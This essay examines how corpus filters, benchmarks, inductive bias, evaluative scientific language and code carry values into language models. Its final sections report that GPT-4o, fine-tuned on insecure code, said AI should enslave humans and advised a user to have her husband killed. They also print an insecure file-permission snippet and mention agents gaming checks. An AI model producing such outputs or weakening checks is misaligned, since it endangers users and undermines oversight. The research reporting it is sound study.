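The toxicity filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, and the quality filters did the opposite. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. At the removal rates in the table, the word list lowers that share only to about 21.2%, while the OpenWebText filter raises it to about 24.7%. The word list has a larger effect on particular groups. Among Western women, the toxicity filters removed mentions of pornographic actors more often than those of any other occupation.

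Both quality filters were also more likely to keep a toxic sentence than an average one. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that other filters had marked as toxic. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of those marked as toxic.

A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The list of sexual words had flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Because the audit covered only flagged sentences, these figures don't show how much of all writing about transgender people the filters remove.

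Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences from the audit, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That isn't an error rate for the whole web, because the sample was chosen to include many cases on which the automatic systems disagreed, and two students are a very small panel. Their reasons are more informative than the percentage. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers invisible, though both groups included similar advertisements. One student also wanted to keep a description of how clinicians examine warts, which a toxicity classifier had flagged. Somebody compiling a purely medical corpus would have to weigh the harms of two possible errors, as the toxicologists did with the word "harmless".

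Readers can't tell what was removed from a filtered corpus without the unfiltered crawl or the filtering code. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that most developers don't publish the code needed to reproduce their filters.

### "High quality" as a chosen standard

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain how a typical quality classifier works. Developers choose a small reference collection, train a classifier to tell it apart from the raw crawl, score every page in the crawl, and keep the top fraction. For an ideal classifier, the score of a page *x* is

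*s*(*x*) = *p*ref(*x*) / (*p*ref(*x*) + *p*crawl(*x*)),

where the two probabilities measure how likely the page is in the reference collection and in the crawl. A page that is three times as likely in the reference collection scores 3/4. Truth, clarity and usefulness do not appear in the formula. They affect the score only as far as they distinguish the chosen collection from the rest of the web, and a different collection would make different pages "high quality".

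To see what such scores select for, Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters (adjustable weights) on data filtered with different reference collections, then tested them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Stricter filtering generally raised the test scores. Using ARC-Easy itself as the reference collection worked best, while using a collection of mathematical web pages lowered the scores when the filter was very strict. With some collections, strict filtering even made the models worse at predicting the reference collection than no filtering did, so the filter was improving test scores without making the training data more like the text meant to represent quality.

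They also propose a stricter definition of quality, under which training on the cleaner of two datasets should help a model predict even the text in the dirtier one. Mixtures of clean and deliberately corrupted documents passed this test, so quality need not be entirely a matter of taste. The subsets that the usual classifiers selected did not, which suggests that the classifiers' scores mostly track style and subject.

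Developers might one day do without these filters. In experiments on a sample of 670 million tokens, Mohri and colleagues found that models trained on the unfiltered text eventually outperformed those trained on any of the five filtered versions, if they were large enough and trained for long enough. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order. For the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, they predict that training without filtering could become the best option at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, far more than developers now use to train a model. Until then, developers filter partly to save computing power, and those who can process only some of the web have to decide which part matters most.

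Even without a filter, researchers still judge a model by some standard. Mohri and colleagues judged their models mainly by how well they predicted the English part of a cleaned web corpus, a set of educational pages, and a set of synthetic texts. When they say that unfiltered text is best, they mean it is best for predicting text of these kinds. The unfiltered crawl also contains only what people put online and the archive collected.

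### Values in benchmarks

If developers choose their filters by benchmark scores, the values in a benchmark can influence which documents a model learns from. A benchmark is a dataset with a way of scoring performance on it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that benchmark designers can't avoid ethical values, meaning broad judgements about which actions or outcomes are more worthwhile. They compare benchmarks with IQ tests. "Intelligence" is a thick term: it both describes people's abilities and praises them, so deciding which abilities count as intelligence involves deciding which ones deserve praise.

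Some intelligence researchers have tried to avoid this problem with a statistical definition. They give people many mental tasks and calculate *g*, a hidden factor that accounts for why the same people tend to do well on all of them. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that this helps at best with the most general level of ability and doesn't determine how to divide up more specific abilities, such as working memory. Another long-standing worry is that *g* might vary with the set of tasks. Statistics also can't determine whether a test is valid, if valid means that it predicts success in activities people consider important. Designers of machine learning benchmarks likewise have to choose the tasks and decide what a good score should predict.

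They also describe path dependence, in which a benchmark and the methods that do well on it reinforce each other. A filter that favours pages resembling school science questions will produce models that do well on such questions, and their success will make both the filter and the test look sound. Similarly, a code benchmark that counts only whether programs pass their tests would give the readable sorting function and an unreadable equivalent the same mark. A developer who filters code by that benchmark has decided, perhaps without thinking about it, that readability doesn't matter.

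### Why data never settle on a single rule

A learning algorithm has to generalise from the examples in the corpus to new cases, and the examples alone can't determine how. Suppose a learner sees three points: (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The rule *y* = *x* fits them perfectly. So does

*y* = *x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3),

since the extra term is zero at all three points. At *x* = 4, the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 10. Multiplying the extra term by a constant produces a rule that fits the data and gives any value we like at 4. A fourth point, (4, 4), would eliminate all of these alternatives, but adding a factor of (*x* − 4) brings them back for *x* = 5. However many points there are, infinitely many rules will fit them and disagree about the next one.

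The sorting function's test has the same weakness. It requires that [3, 1, 2] become [1, 2, 3], which can be done by sorting the list or by moving its first item to the end. But given [2, 3, 1], sorting produces [1, 2, 3], while moving the first item to the end produces [3, 1, 2]. The function's name suggests sorting, but only to a learner that already treats names as a guide to what code does.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. For example, given points that lie on *y* = *x*, a learner that can only draw straight lines will choose that line over any curve that also passes through them. Computer scientists have proved several "no-free-lunch" theorems about the need for such a bias. In the simplest version, a learner knows whether each of two emails is spam and has to guess about a third. If "spam" and "not spam" are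 equally likely for the third email whatever the first two were, every method of guessing is right half the time. The same holds with more cases if every way of labelling the unseen ones is equally likely.

That version assumes that all labellings are equally likely, which is a strange premise because nobody could learn anything in such a world. A weaker version, which doesn't need this assumption, is that for every learning algorithm there are possible situations in which it will probably do badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, conclude that any algorithm we think of as purely data-driven must have an inherent inductive bias, which needs justification.

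### Two arguments from bias to values

In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, Dotan (2020) used a no-free-lunch theorem to argue that choosing between theories requires non-epistemic values. If we assume nothing about the problem, predictive accuracy can't favour one theory over another. Other epistemic values, such as simplicity, can't settle the choice either, because we would have to justify them without appealing to accuracy. Non-epistemic values are then the natural way to decide. Dotan says the argument holds regardless of human limitations and subject matter because it starts from a theorem, so it would apply even to a corpus of dry scientific text.

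Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no selfish interests could build a value-free algorithm. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machine learning generalises from data, and data are compatible with many generalisations.
2. So engineers need assumptions that don't come from the data, which Johnson calls canons of inference.
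3. Defenders of the value-free ideal would allow only epistemic canons, such as accuracy and simplicity.
4. But nobody can separate epistemic from non-epistemic canons cleanly.
5. So values are part of how the algorithm works.

Johnson supports the fourth step with Longino's argument about the reasons for preferring simplicity. Johnson also gives the argument a second reading, in which simplicity itself takes on the values of its setting. Johnson's example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 at the same dose for men and women. Treating the male body as the standard was simple, but research twenty years later found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should have.

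Johnson also applies the argument from inductive risk. An image recogniser that is right 75% of the time is accurate enough to switch on office lights when somebody walks in, but not to stop a car before it hits a pedestrian. Johnson sets aside imaginary algorithms that run on fictitious data and affect nobody, but the argument would cover a narrow system that people use for science or programming.

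### Is an inductive bias a value?

In *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft dated 19 December 2025, Tom Sterkenburg examines both arguments. Sterkenburg accepts that every learner needs an inductive bias but disputes that this bias is a value. Sterkenburg considers an algorithm value-laden if its engineers made their choices because of values. A learning algorithm combines a general rule for learning from data with assumptions about the particular domain. For example, someone studying crystals may assume that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form, and infer the form of all other samples from a single one. That assumption goes beyond the data, but the researcher makes it because they believe it is true.

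This is a good reply to Dotan. An engineer can choose assumptions because they seem likely to make predictions accurate for the problem at hand, which is an epistemic reason. The theorem shows that the engineer needs some assumption, but not that a moral or political value has to supply it. Sterkenburg also notes that if someone demands an ultimate justification for learning from experience, which David Hume thought impossible, non-epistemic values can't provide it either.

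Sterkenburg objects to Johnson that we can't simply treat factual assumptions as epistemic values and then apply the argument that epistemic and non-epistemic values are inseparable. In learning theory, even simplicity need not be valued for its own sake. An engineer can prefer simple rules because, under standard assumptions, a learner restricted to a sufficiently simple class of rules will, given enough data, probably choose one that is nearly as accurate as the best in the class.

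The Ambien example fits Sterkenburg's distinction better than Johnson's argument. "Men and women clear this drug at the same rate" is a factual claim, and a false one. Researchers deserve criticism for relying on it without checking while women bore the risk. Johnson could plausibly answer that the assumption seemed natural only in a society that treats men as the standard case. But then the value explains why people made the assumption, which is still about metabolism. Andrews (2025) makes a compatible distinction in *The Immortal Science of ML*, arguing that machine learning can't be free of theory and treating whether it can be free of values as a separate question.

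Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees that non-epistemic judgements are unavoidable in practice. One of the draft's examples is a 1989 neural network for reading handwritten postcodes. Its designers assumed that a shape detector useful in one part of an image would be useful elsewhere, which is a belief about images. But they also needed a loss function, the formula that measures how wrong an output is. They used squared error because the training method can't work with a simple count of mistakes, which would have been the obvious choice. Knowledge of handwriting didn't determine that decision or the random numbers that training started from. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such practical reasons belong with social and ethical values. Grouping them together would make "value-laden" a much less interesting criticism.

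Beliefs about the data may also explain less of a model's design than the postcode example suggests. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) argue that scientists mostly build machine learning models without drawing on the theory of their field. If a team trains a standard architecture on code because it worked well on news articles, beliefs about code are unlikely to explain every detail of the design. Habit, cost and convenience probably account for much of the rest. Sterkenburg concedes that the clean division between a learning rule and its bias is more questionable for today's deep learning.

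Sterkenburg doesn't discuss the argument from inductive risk, so Johnson's point about office lights and cars still stands. That point is about which errors an engineer should tolerate, and knowledge about images can't settle that question.

### What would remain if every document were neutral

A corpus could contain only the melting points of chemical compounds, all measured correctly. Somebody would still have chosen the compounds, and a list of medicines reflects different priorities from a list of explosives. The learning algorithm would also have some bias in how it predicts the melting points of other compounds, perhaps that similar molecules melt at similar temperatures. On Sterkenburg's account, which seems right here, that bias is an assumption about chemistry and doesn't introduce any values.

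In ordinary pretraining, the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and every token counts equally. A compound that appears ten times in the corpus therefore has ten times the influence of one that appears once. If the model gives the correct digit the same probability for an explosive as for candle wax, the loss is the same, although a mistake about the explosive could be far more dangerous. Engineers could weight the explosive more heavily, so treating all errors as equally bad is also a judgement about how much they matter, even if nobody made it deliberately.

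A corpus of neutral documents still reflects value-driven choices, and training adds more of them. A model trained on the melting points would not necessarily acquire a preference from those choices. It could predict melting points more accurately for wax than for explosives without preferring wax. But the learning method can also affect preferences, as Nief and colleagues showed by comparing fine-tuning methods. To find out whether a filter or an algorithm has given a model a preference, researchers would have to change only that step, train again, and compare what the two models choose.

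## What goals and values does scientific writing carry?

Most scientific documents are prose written to convince people of something, rather than bare data like a table of melting points, and they often begin with why the subject matters. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas et al., 2022) describes a language model that Meta trained mainly on scientific papers. It opens with the sentence "Information overload is a major obstacle to scientific progress." This is a factual claim, but it also presupposes that scientific progress is worth having. Scientific writing carries values and purposes in several other ways, some much easier to edit out than others.

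### Aims and instructions

Authors state many of their purposes openly. They explain in the introduction what they hoped to find out, and in the methods section what they did and why. Taylor and colleagues, for example, state their purpose before their method: "To measure toxicity we use the RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) benchmark." Medical papers usually also report that the patients consented, which shows readers what kind of experiment the profession considers acceptable.

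Laboratory protocols and textbook exercises go further and tell the reader what to do. "Heat the solution until it turns blue" gives a result and a way to reach it, much as the test in the sorting function shows what the code has to achieve. If an editor turned the instruction into a report ("We heated the solution. It turned blue."), it would lose its most useful part, because it would no longer tell a chemist repeating the procedure when to stop heating.

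### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Thick terms are harder to deal with. When we call somebody selfish, we say that they put themselves first and, normally, that this is bad. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who introduced the label "thick" in 1985, described such concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Philosophers have long disputed whether the evaluation and the description can be separated, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out the dispute in detail. Williams and Hilary Putnam held that they can't, because a thick concept fuses the two. R. M. Hare, Simon Blackburn, and Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka are among those who think they can, at least in principle.

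The best-known argument against separation comes from John McDowell. Applied to the word "lewd", it runs roughly as follows:

1. If "lewd" were a plain description with a judgement added, an outsider could learn which things a community calls lewd from the description alone.
2. But an outsider with no grasp of the community's sexual morality could not predict how its members would apply the word to new cases.
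3. So no plain description picks out the same things as "lewd".

Someone who believes in separation can accept this conclusion. Stephan Burton suggests that a thick term means something like "bad in a certain way because of this particular instance of putting oneself first". Which instances are bad depends on their details, so the description alone won't predict how people use the word, but the description and the evaluation are still distinct. Pekka Väyrynen doubts that the evaluation is part of the word's meaning at all, and argues that listeners infer it because people rarely use such words neutrally.

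A model that learns by prediction can learn that "selfish" tends to appear near criticism, whether or not the evaluation is part of the word's meaning. The question matters more to an editor who wants to remove evaluation from a corpus. If Hare is right that description and evaluation can be separated, the editor can replace each thick term with its description and lose only the evaluation. If Williams and Putnam are right that they can't, the editor will lose some of the content too.

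If McDowell's second premise is true, a language model that applies "cruel" correctly to new cases must represent something of the outlook behind the word, though it need not share that outlook.

### Claims about well-being

The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova writes about thick terms that scientists can't easily avoid. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls an empirical claim "mixed" if it relates two variables and the definition of at least one presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement. One example is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being." Some psychologists measure well-being as a balance of positive over negative emotions, some as satisfaction with life, and others as flourishing, which includes competence and a sense of meaning. A researcher who chooses one of these measures takes a position on what makes a life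 go well, even if they are just using the field's standard questionnaire.

The choice limits what researchers can find. As Alexandrova points out, researchers using a life-satisfaction questionnaire can't discover someone who is doing well but complains constantly, and those measuring emotions can't discover a tortured artist who is flourishing. Better evidence would settle the toxicologists' disagreement over "harmless", but it doesn't solve this problem. We could be certain that long commutes make people less satisfied with their lives and still disagree about whether that lowers their well-being.

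Ernest Nagel thought that science could avoid such judgements by distinguishing between appraising something by an ideal and estimating how far it has the features that the ideal requires. Alexandrova works out what this would mean for the claim that happiness is not always conducive to well-being. The rewritten version is conditional: if well-being is good functioning across many areas of life, then happiness can impede it. (The word "good" is still there, so somebody would have to define good functioning as well.)

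Alexandrova objects that this only moves the value judgement to the choice of definition. Scientists can't simply adopt the definition of the community they study, because communities disagree internally. There are also too many definitions to test them all, including one that defines well-being as knowledge of God. Nor can scientists simply leave the choice to philosophers, because similar choices come up throughout a study, such as which kinds of parental involvement count as healthy. Alexandrova adds that scientists often make these choices better than outsiders because they know the facts. For example, psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial for children partly because they had seen how living in institutions affected orphans.

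These are good objections to Nagel's plan for science, but rewriting claims as conditionals would still bring a corpus closer to having no evaluative sentences, because a conditional doesn't endorse the definition it starts from. The corpus would still reflect value-driven choices. If thousands of its conditionals used life satisfaction as the definition and three used knowledge of God, a model would learn to predict the first definition more often.

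The same kind of editing can be tried on four common scientific words. The sentence about East Saint Louis is Alexandrova's example, and the other sentences and all the figures are invented.

| Original | Rewritten | What the rewriting leaves open or loses |
|---|---|---|
| "The compound is toxic to rats" | "Half the rats that ate 5 mg per kilogram died within 14 days" | Very little |
| "Living in East Saint Louis harms health" | "Residents die younger and more of them have asthma" | Which conditions matter |
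| "This engine is more efficient" | "It turns 40% of its heat into work, and the other turns 30%" | Why work is the output to count |
| "The crayfish is invasive" | "It arrived in 1975 and now lives in 60 rivers" | Any claim that it does harm |

"Toxic" gives the least trouble in a single sentence, but toxicologists also apply the word to substances that cause tumours or infertility, and it's hard to say what all these effects have in common without mentioning harm. "Healthy" has the same problem to a greater degree. The World Health Organization's 1946 definition requires complete physical, mental and social well-being, so anyone who spells out "health" in this sense has to use the psychologists' three measures again.

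Whether something is "efficient" depends on what somebody wants. Heat is waste in an engine but the product of a heater. Economists call an allocation efficient if nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. That is purely descriptive if "better off" only means "gets more of what they prefer", but Alexandrova notes that economists have often treated getting what one prefers as the definition of well-being, needing no defence. In the words of one UK Treasury economist, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Some ecologists use "invasive" for any introduced species that spreads, and for them the rewritten sentence loses only a military metaphor. Others reserve the word for species that do damage, and for them the sentence loses its main point, which is that the species is harmful.

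An editor could therefore remove most of the evaluation by replacing general terms with measurements, one sentence at a time. The text would be longer and less general, and the editor would have to decide which measurements are worth including.

### What the heart is for

Biologists routinely describe what things are for. Galactica's training corpus includes protein database entries that have a section headed "Function". The entry for one type of collagen reads in part: "It is essential for the normal embryonic development of the skeleton." William Harvey wrote in 1616 that the heart's chief function was to pump blood. The heart also makes a thumping noise, but nobody thinks the noise is its function.

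Philosophers have tried to explain this difference without assuming that anybody designed the heart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026), most of them want an account of function to exclude lucky side effects, such as the nose's usefulness for holding up glasses, and to allow for malfunction.

Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and blood circulates because hearts are there. Christopher Boorse objected that this definition counts too many things as functions. Suppose gas escapes from a broken hose and knocks out the only scientist who could repair the hose. The break is still there because it releases gas, but releasing gas is not its function.

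Ruth Millikan avoids such cases by appealing to natural selection. Roughly, pumping is the heart's function because ancestors whose hearts pumped left more descendants, and that is why there are hearts today. A damaged heart has the same ancestry, so it still has this function, which it fails to perform. Critics reply that Harvey knew what the heart was for long before anyone knew about natural selection. Millikan answers that her theory is about what functions are, not what Harvey or anyone else had in mind.

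In 1975, Robert Cummins instead defined a part's function as its contribution to something the whole system can do, as pumping contributes to the delivery of oxygen. This definition also applies to the pistons of a car, and even to a part's contribution to disease or death. On this account there is no malfunction, so a heart with a hole in it that circulates too little blood lacks the function.

Of the three accounts, only Cummins's removes purpose from the text, and only if biologists write in its terms, as in "Hearts pump blood, which contributes to the delivery of oxygen." This sentence doesn't say what hearts are for or set a standard that a heart could fail to meet, although someone still chose to study oxygen delivery and ignore the sound hearts make. Wright and Millikan explain why biologists may talk of purposes without believing in a designer, but their accounts don't change what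 biologists write. A model would learn from the textbook's wording, whichever philosopher is right about what it means.

A purpose of this kind also needn't be something anyone values. The malaria parasite has proteins whose function is to hide it from the immune system, and a biologist can write this down without wanting the parasite to survive. Galactica learned to predict such statements to some extent. Given only the amino acid sequence of a protein from a rock hyrax, it reproduced the database's description of the protein's function. Taylor and colleagues think it matched the sequence to similar ones in its training data. This shows that the model could represent a protein's function, but it isn't evidence that the model cared about that function.

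### Purposes that scientists add

Scientists sometimes accept purposes that their own theories rule out. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, asked 80 physical scientists to judge one-sentence explanations true or false. Some wrongly gave nature a purpose, for example "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe." Half the scientists had about three seconds per sentence and accepted 29% of these explanations, while the rest had no time limit and accepted 15%. The hurried scientists remained accurate on other sentences, so general carelessness doesn't explain the gap. However, some may have read "so that" as "with the result that".

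Students and members of the public accepted more of these explanations than the scientists did. In a follow-up study, according to The Psychologist, academics in the humanities accepted no more of them than the scientists did. A long education of any kind seems to reduce the tendency to accept them, and scientific training has no special effect. Kelemen and colleagues interpret purpose-based thinking as a default that education suppresses. Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) cite the results under time pressure as evidence that such explanations may take less mental effort.

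On either reading, the experiment measured snap judgements, whereas scientists revise journal articles and referees review them. The 15% figure for unhurried scientists is probably the better guide to published science, though it measures which sentences scientists accept, not which ones they write. Lecture transcripts may well contain more mistaken claims about purpose than papers.

Writers can also introduce values through how they tell a story. In *The Egg and the Sperm*, the anthropologist Martin (1991) found that biology textbooks cast the two cells as a traditional woman and man. The egg "is transported" along the fallopian tube, while the sperm travels, delivers its genes and penetrates. Some textbooks described egg production as wasteful. Martin points out that they didn't say the same of sperm production, although a woman releases about 500 eggs and a man making 100 million sperm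 a day for sixty years produces more than two trillion. Martin also describes research which found that sperm swim forward only weakly and that the egg's surface catches them. Even after this, some researchers wrote as if only the sperm were active.

A list of value words would not detect this bias, because "transported" is a neutral word and the egg does get moved. The bias lies in a pattern of verbs over many pages, and a model trained to predict the next word after "the egg" or "the sperm" will learn patterns like that. However, Martin's evidence consists of quotations from older textbooks, which don't show how common the pattern was or whether it has lasted. In this case the bias is easy to remove, since "Cilia move the egg and a tail moves the sperm" treats both cells alike without losing any biological information.

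### A model trained mainly on science

Galactica offers a direct, though dated, test of what a model learns from scientific text. Its corpus contained 106 billion tokens, with 83% from papers, 7% from code, 6.5% from reference works and 1% from filtered web pages. Taylor and colleagues compared the largest version with two general models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, on two tests of stereotyping. Both measure how often a model gives a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences, so an unbiased model would score 50.

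| Test | GPT-3 | OPT | Galactica |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 67.2 | 69.5 | 60.5 |
| Gender | 62.6 | 65.7 | 51.9 |
| Nationality | 61.6 | 62.9 | 51.6 |
| Disability | 76.7 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Sexual orientation | 76.2 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| Age | 64.4 | 67.8 | 69.0 |
| StereoSet, overall | 60.8 | 59.9 | 56.2 |

Galactica was clearly less biased overall, and close to neutral on gender and nationality. It was no better than the others on sexual orientation, but CrowS-Pairs has only 84 sentence pairs in that category, so the differences amount to one pair either way. Galactica was about as good as OPT at telling sensible sentences from irrelevant ones, so poor command of English doesn't explain its better StereoSet score. But StereoSet is the weaker of the two tests. In *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) had people check samples from both, and 80% of the CrowS-Pairs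 examples passed, compared with 62% of StereoSet's.

Galactica's text also scored as much less toxic than that of the other models, even after very toxic prompts. Taylor and colleagues had it continue 5,000 prompts, 25 times each, and scored the results with an automatic classifier. The low scores may partly reflect style, because a classifier that detects insults could easily miss a racist theory written in the calm prose of a 1920s journal.

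Taylor and colleagues suggest that scientific text contains fewer stereotypes, and that OPT learned some of its stereotypes from Reddit. That is plausible, but the models also differed in size and training, and Taylor and colleagues did not separate the effects of the papers in Galactica's corpus from those of the task prompts it also included. All three models are now obsolete, and the scores are based on the probabilities the models assigned to sentences, which is closer to measuring imitation than preference.

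Two other results suggest that training a model on scientific writing doesn't directly give it scientists' values. Scientists aim at truth, but Galactica chose the true answer to only 26% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 21% for OPT. When Galactica predicted which paper an author would cite, its predictions were also more biased towards popular papers than the citations in the literature it was trained on.

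### Do mathematics and physics pass?

Mathematics and physics contain far fewer thick terms than medicine and economics. Alexandrova finds mixed claims mainly in the social and medical sciences, and sometimes in biology and environmental science. A medical corpus without "healthy", "disorder" or "adverse effect" would be hard to read. Economists need "unemployment", which requires a view on who is out of work involuntarily. Physicists use "efficiency", but they define it as a ratio, so people with different values will calculate the same number.

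Mathematicians use some value words without evaluating anything. A perfect number is just a number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Hare noticed the same thing in sewage manuals, where "good effluent" is a technical term. "Valid" is less clear, since the philosopher Sophia Arbeiter argues that validity is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. If so, the value involved is presumably epistemic.

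Purposes are another matter. Physics textbooks say that light takes the path of least time, as if it had somewhere to be, but physicists can derive the same path from equations that describe the light at each point, so this purpose is easy to remove. Mathematical proofs are full of purposes that the reader is supposed to adopt. "It suffices to show that *n* is even" replaces one goal with an easier one, and "choose *k* large enough that the sum exceeds 1" gives an instruction together with its reason. Without such phrases the argument might still be valid, but a student would find it much harder to follow. (Proofs that machines write without any of these words are a different kind of corpus.)

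A collection of mathematics papers might therefore suit a developer who wants to keep moral and political judgements out of a model, if someone removed the introductions and acknowledgements. But proofs show people pursuing goals on almost every page, so the collection would not suit a developer who wants a model never to see that.

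## What goals and values do code and its documentation carry?

Some purposes are easy to delete from code, but others are part of what makes the program work. A computer can run a program without anything written for the reader's benefit, whereas a student would find a proof hard to follow without phrases like "it suffices to show." A developer who wants to keep purposes out of a corpus might therefore prefer code to proofs. However, there is experimental evidence that fine-tuning a language model on replies containing only code can change how it answers questions about marriage and politics. Researchers disagree about how much of that effect comes from the code and how much from what the model had already learned.

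### Purposes that the computer ignores and purposes that it needs

A function that sorts scores would work just as well if it had no docstring and was called `f`. Names and docstrings are for people, so a simple script could strip them from a whole corpus. Issue reports, in which users tell developers about a problem, are harder to clean. A user might write, "sort_scores crashes when a student has no score. It should put missing scores last." The user states a fact and then makes a demand. A corpus that pairs such reports with the changes that resolved them contains many examples of programmers giving people what they want.

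"Must" and "should" can express either a technical requirement or a value. "The list must contain only numbers" means that the function will fail otherwise, and an editor could reword it to say so. "You must never store passwords as plain text" expresses a value, because the program will run even if somebody ignores the rule, which exists to protect people. As a rough test, a rule expresses a value if the program still works when somebody breaks it.

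Rules of the second kind are prominent in instruction files for coding agents, which are language models that edit and run programs over many steps. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) reproduces one such file, which includes the rule "Never make a check pass by weakening the check" and forbids the agent to make up results or citations. These rules require honesty, and an agent could often score higher by breaking them.

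Other purposes are part of the program itself. An objective function is a formula that scores possible results so that a program can search for better ones. In one of Liang and colleagues' tasks, from a programming contest, a program has to draw a polygon around fish on a map. The polygon's score is the number of mackerel inside minus the number of sardines, plus one, with a minimum of zero. A polygon around 50 mackerel and 20 sardines scores 31. The formula contains no evaluative words, but it determines that one sardine cancels out one mackerel, and without it the program would have no goal. The formula doesn't show that anybody cares about mackerel, since the organisers could have made up the story for the contest.

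### What a program does and why somebody wrote it

A program's function is therefore not the same as its author's motive. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, give this example of insecure code:

```python
def copy_file(source, destination):
    shutil.copy(source, destination)
    os.chmod(destination, 0o777)
```

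The second line copies a file. The third gives every user account on the machine permission to read, change and run the copy. Someone could have written this same code because they didn't understand file permissions, wanted to get rid of an error message quickly, were preparing an exercise for a security class, or wanted a way to tamper with the file later.

The program would pass a test that checks whether the file was copied, so by that standard nothing is wrong with it. On Cummins's account of function, the third line's function depends on the larger system. It contributes to easy sharing in a small team's workflow and to unauthorised access in a burglar's plan. "Insecure" is itself a thick term, but here the description, that every account can change the file, is easy to separate from the evaluation.

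The surrounding text is often better evidence of motive than the code. If the user asked for a deliberately bad example, the third line is what they wanted. One such line looks like a mistake, but thousands of programs that each contain a security hole, without any warning, are harder to attribute to chance.

### Values that leave marks in code

Liang and colleagues tested whether values affect code by giving the same tasks to agents with different values. Each agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, improved a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour. At the start of every session it read a short statement of values in its instruction file. Four statements followed the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which opposes openness to change to conservation, and self-enhancement to self-transcendence. As controls, some agents read that they had no inherent values,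 and others read a placebo about birdsong and late-afternoon light. The researchers did ten runs with each statement on each of six tasks. These are the average lengths of the final programs, in lines of code:

| Task | Openness | No values | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a polygon around fish | 1,771 | 949 | 395 |
| Packing circles into a square | 1,541 | 958 | 832 |
| Matching product records | 1,128 | 507 | 506 |
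| Playing the game 2048 | 438 | 306 | 208 |
| Finding formulas that fit data | 2,022 | 1,053 | 890 |
| Playing a hard version of Tetris | 402 | 270 | 197 |

The agents also chose different methods. On the fish task, every openness agent ended up with a program that searches freely shaped regions, while every conservation agent kept to a simpler search that adjusts columns. The openness agents had the highest average score on five of the six tasks.

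Liang and colleagues then compared the programs on about two dozen measures, such as name length and nesting depth, and looked at the five programs most similar to each one. By chance, about 15% of these neighbours would come from an agent with the same statement. The actual figure was between 23% and 38%, depending on the task. After the researchers adjusted for length, it fell to between 19% and 29%, and the figure for circle packing was no longer clearly above chance.

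So someone with many programs for the same task could guess the agents' values better than chance, which means this code doesn't meet the requirement that no values be recoverable from it. A single program would be much weaker evidence. On the product-matching task, agents that had read about birdsong wrote 2,182 lines on average, nearly twice as many as the openness agents.

The result is also less surprising than it may sound, because the statements were partly instructions about programming. The openness statement recommends "a rewrite, a new representation, a different algorithm", and the conservation statement recommends the smallest step that does the job. The self-transcendence statement, which asks the agent to work for the good of everyone affected, is closer to a moral value. It had a smaller effect on length, with 835 lines on the fish task compared with 949 for agents without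 values.

Values can show in code only where the task leaves a choice. When Liang and colleagues kept the main engine of the 2048 program the same and let agents adjust only its settings, the gap between the best and worst average scores shrank from 1.81 to 0.70 standard deviations. They did not train another model on the finished programs, so their study doesn't show whether such a model would pick up the boldness or caution behind them.

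### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Betley and colleagues studied what a model learns from code, first in a February 2025 preprint and then in an extended study published in Nature in January 2026. Their training set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each followed by a reply consisting only of code with a security hole. The requests didn't mention security and the replies didn't mention the hole. According to the published *Peer Review File*, the researchers removed all comments, inspected the variable names and searched for security-related words. "Payload" still appeared five times, as part of ordinary function calls.

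They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on this set. On new programming tasks, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. The researchers also asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Its answers were misaligned, meaning contrary to human values, 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. It said that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who'd had enough of their husband to consider having him killed. Betley and colleagues call this spread from a narrow task to unrelated harmful behaviour "emergent misalignment".

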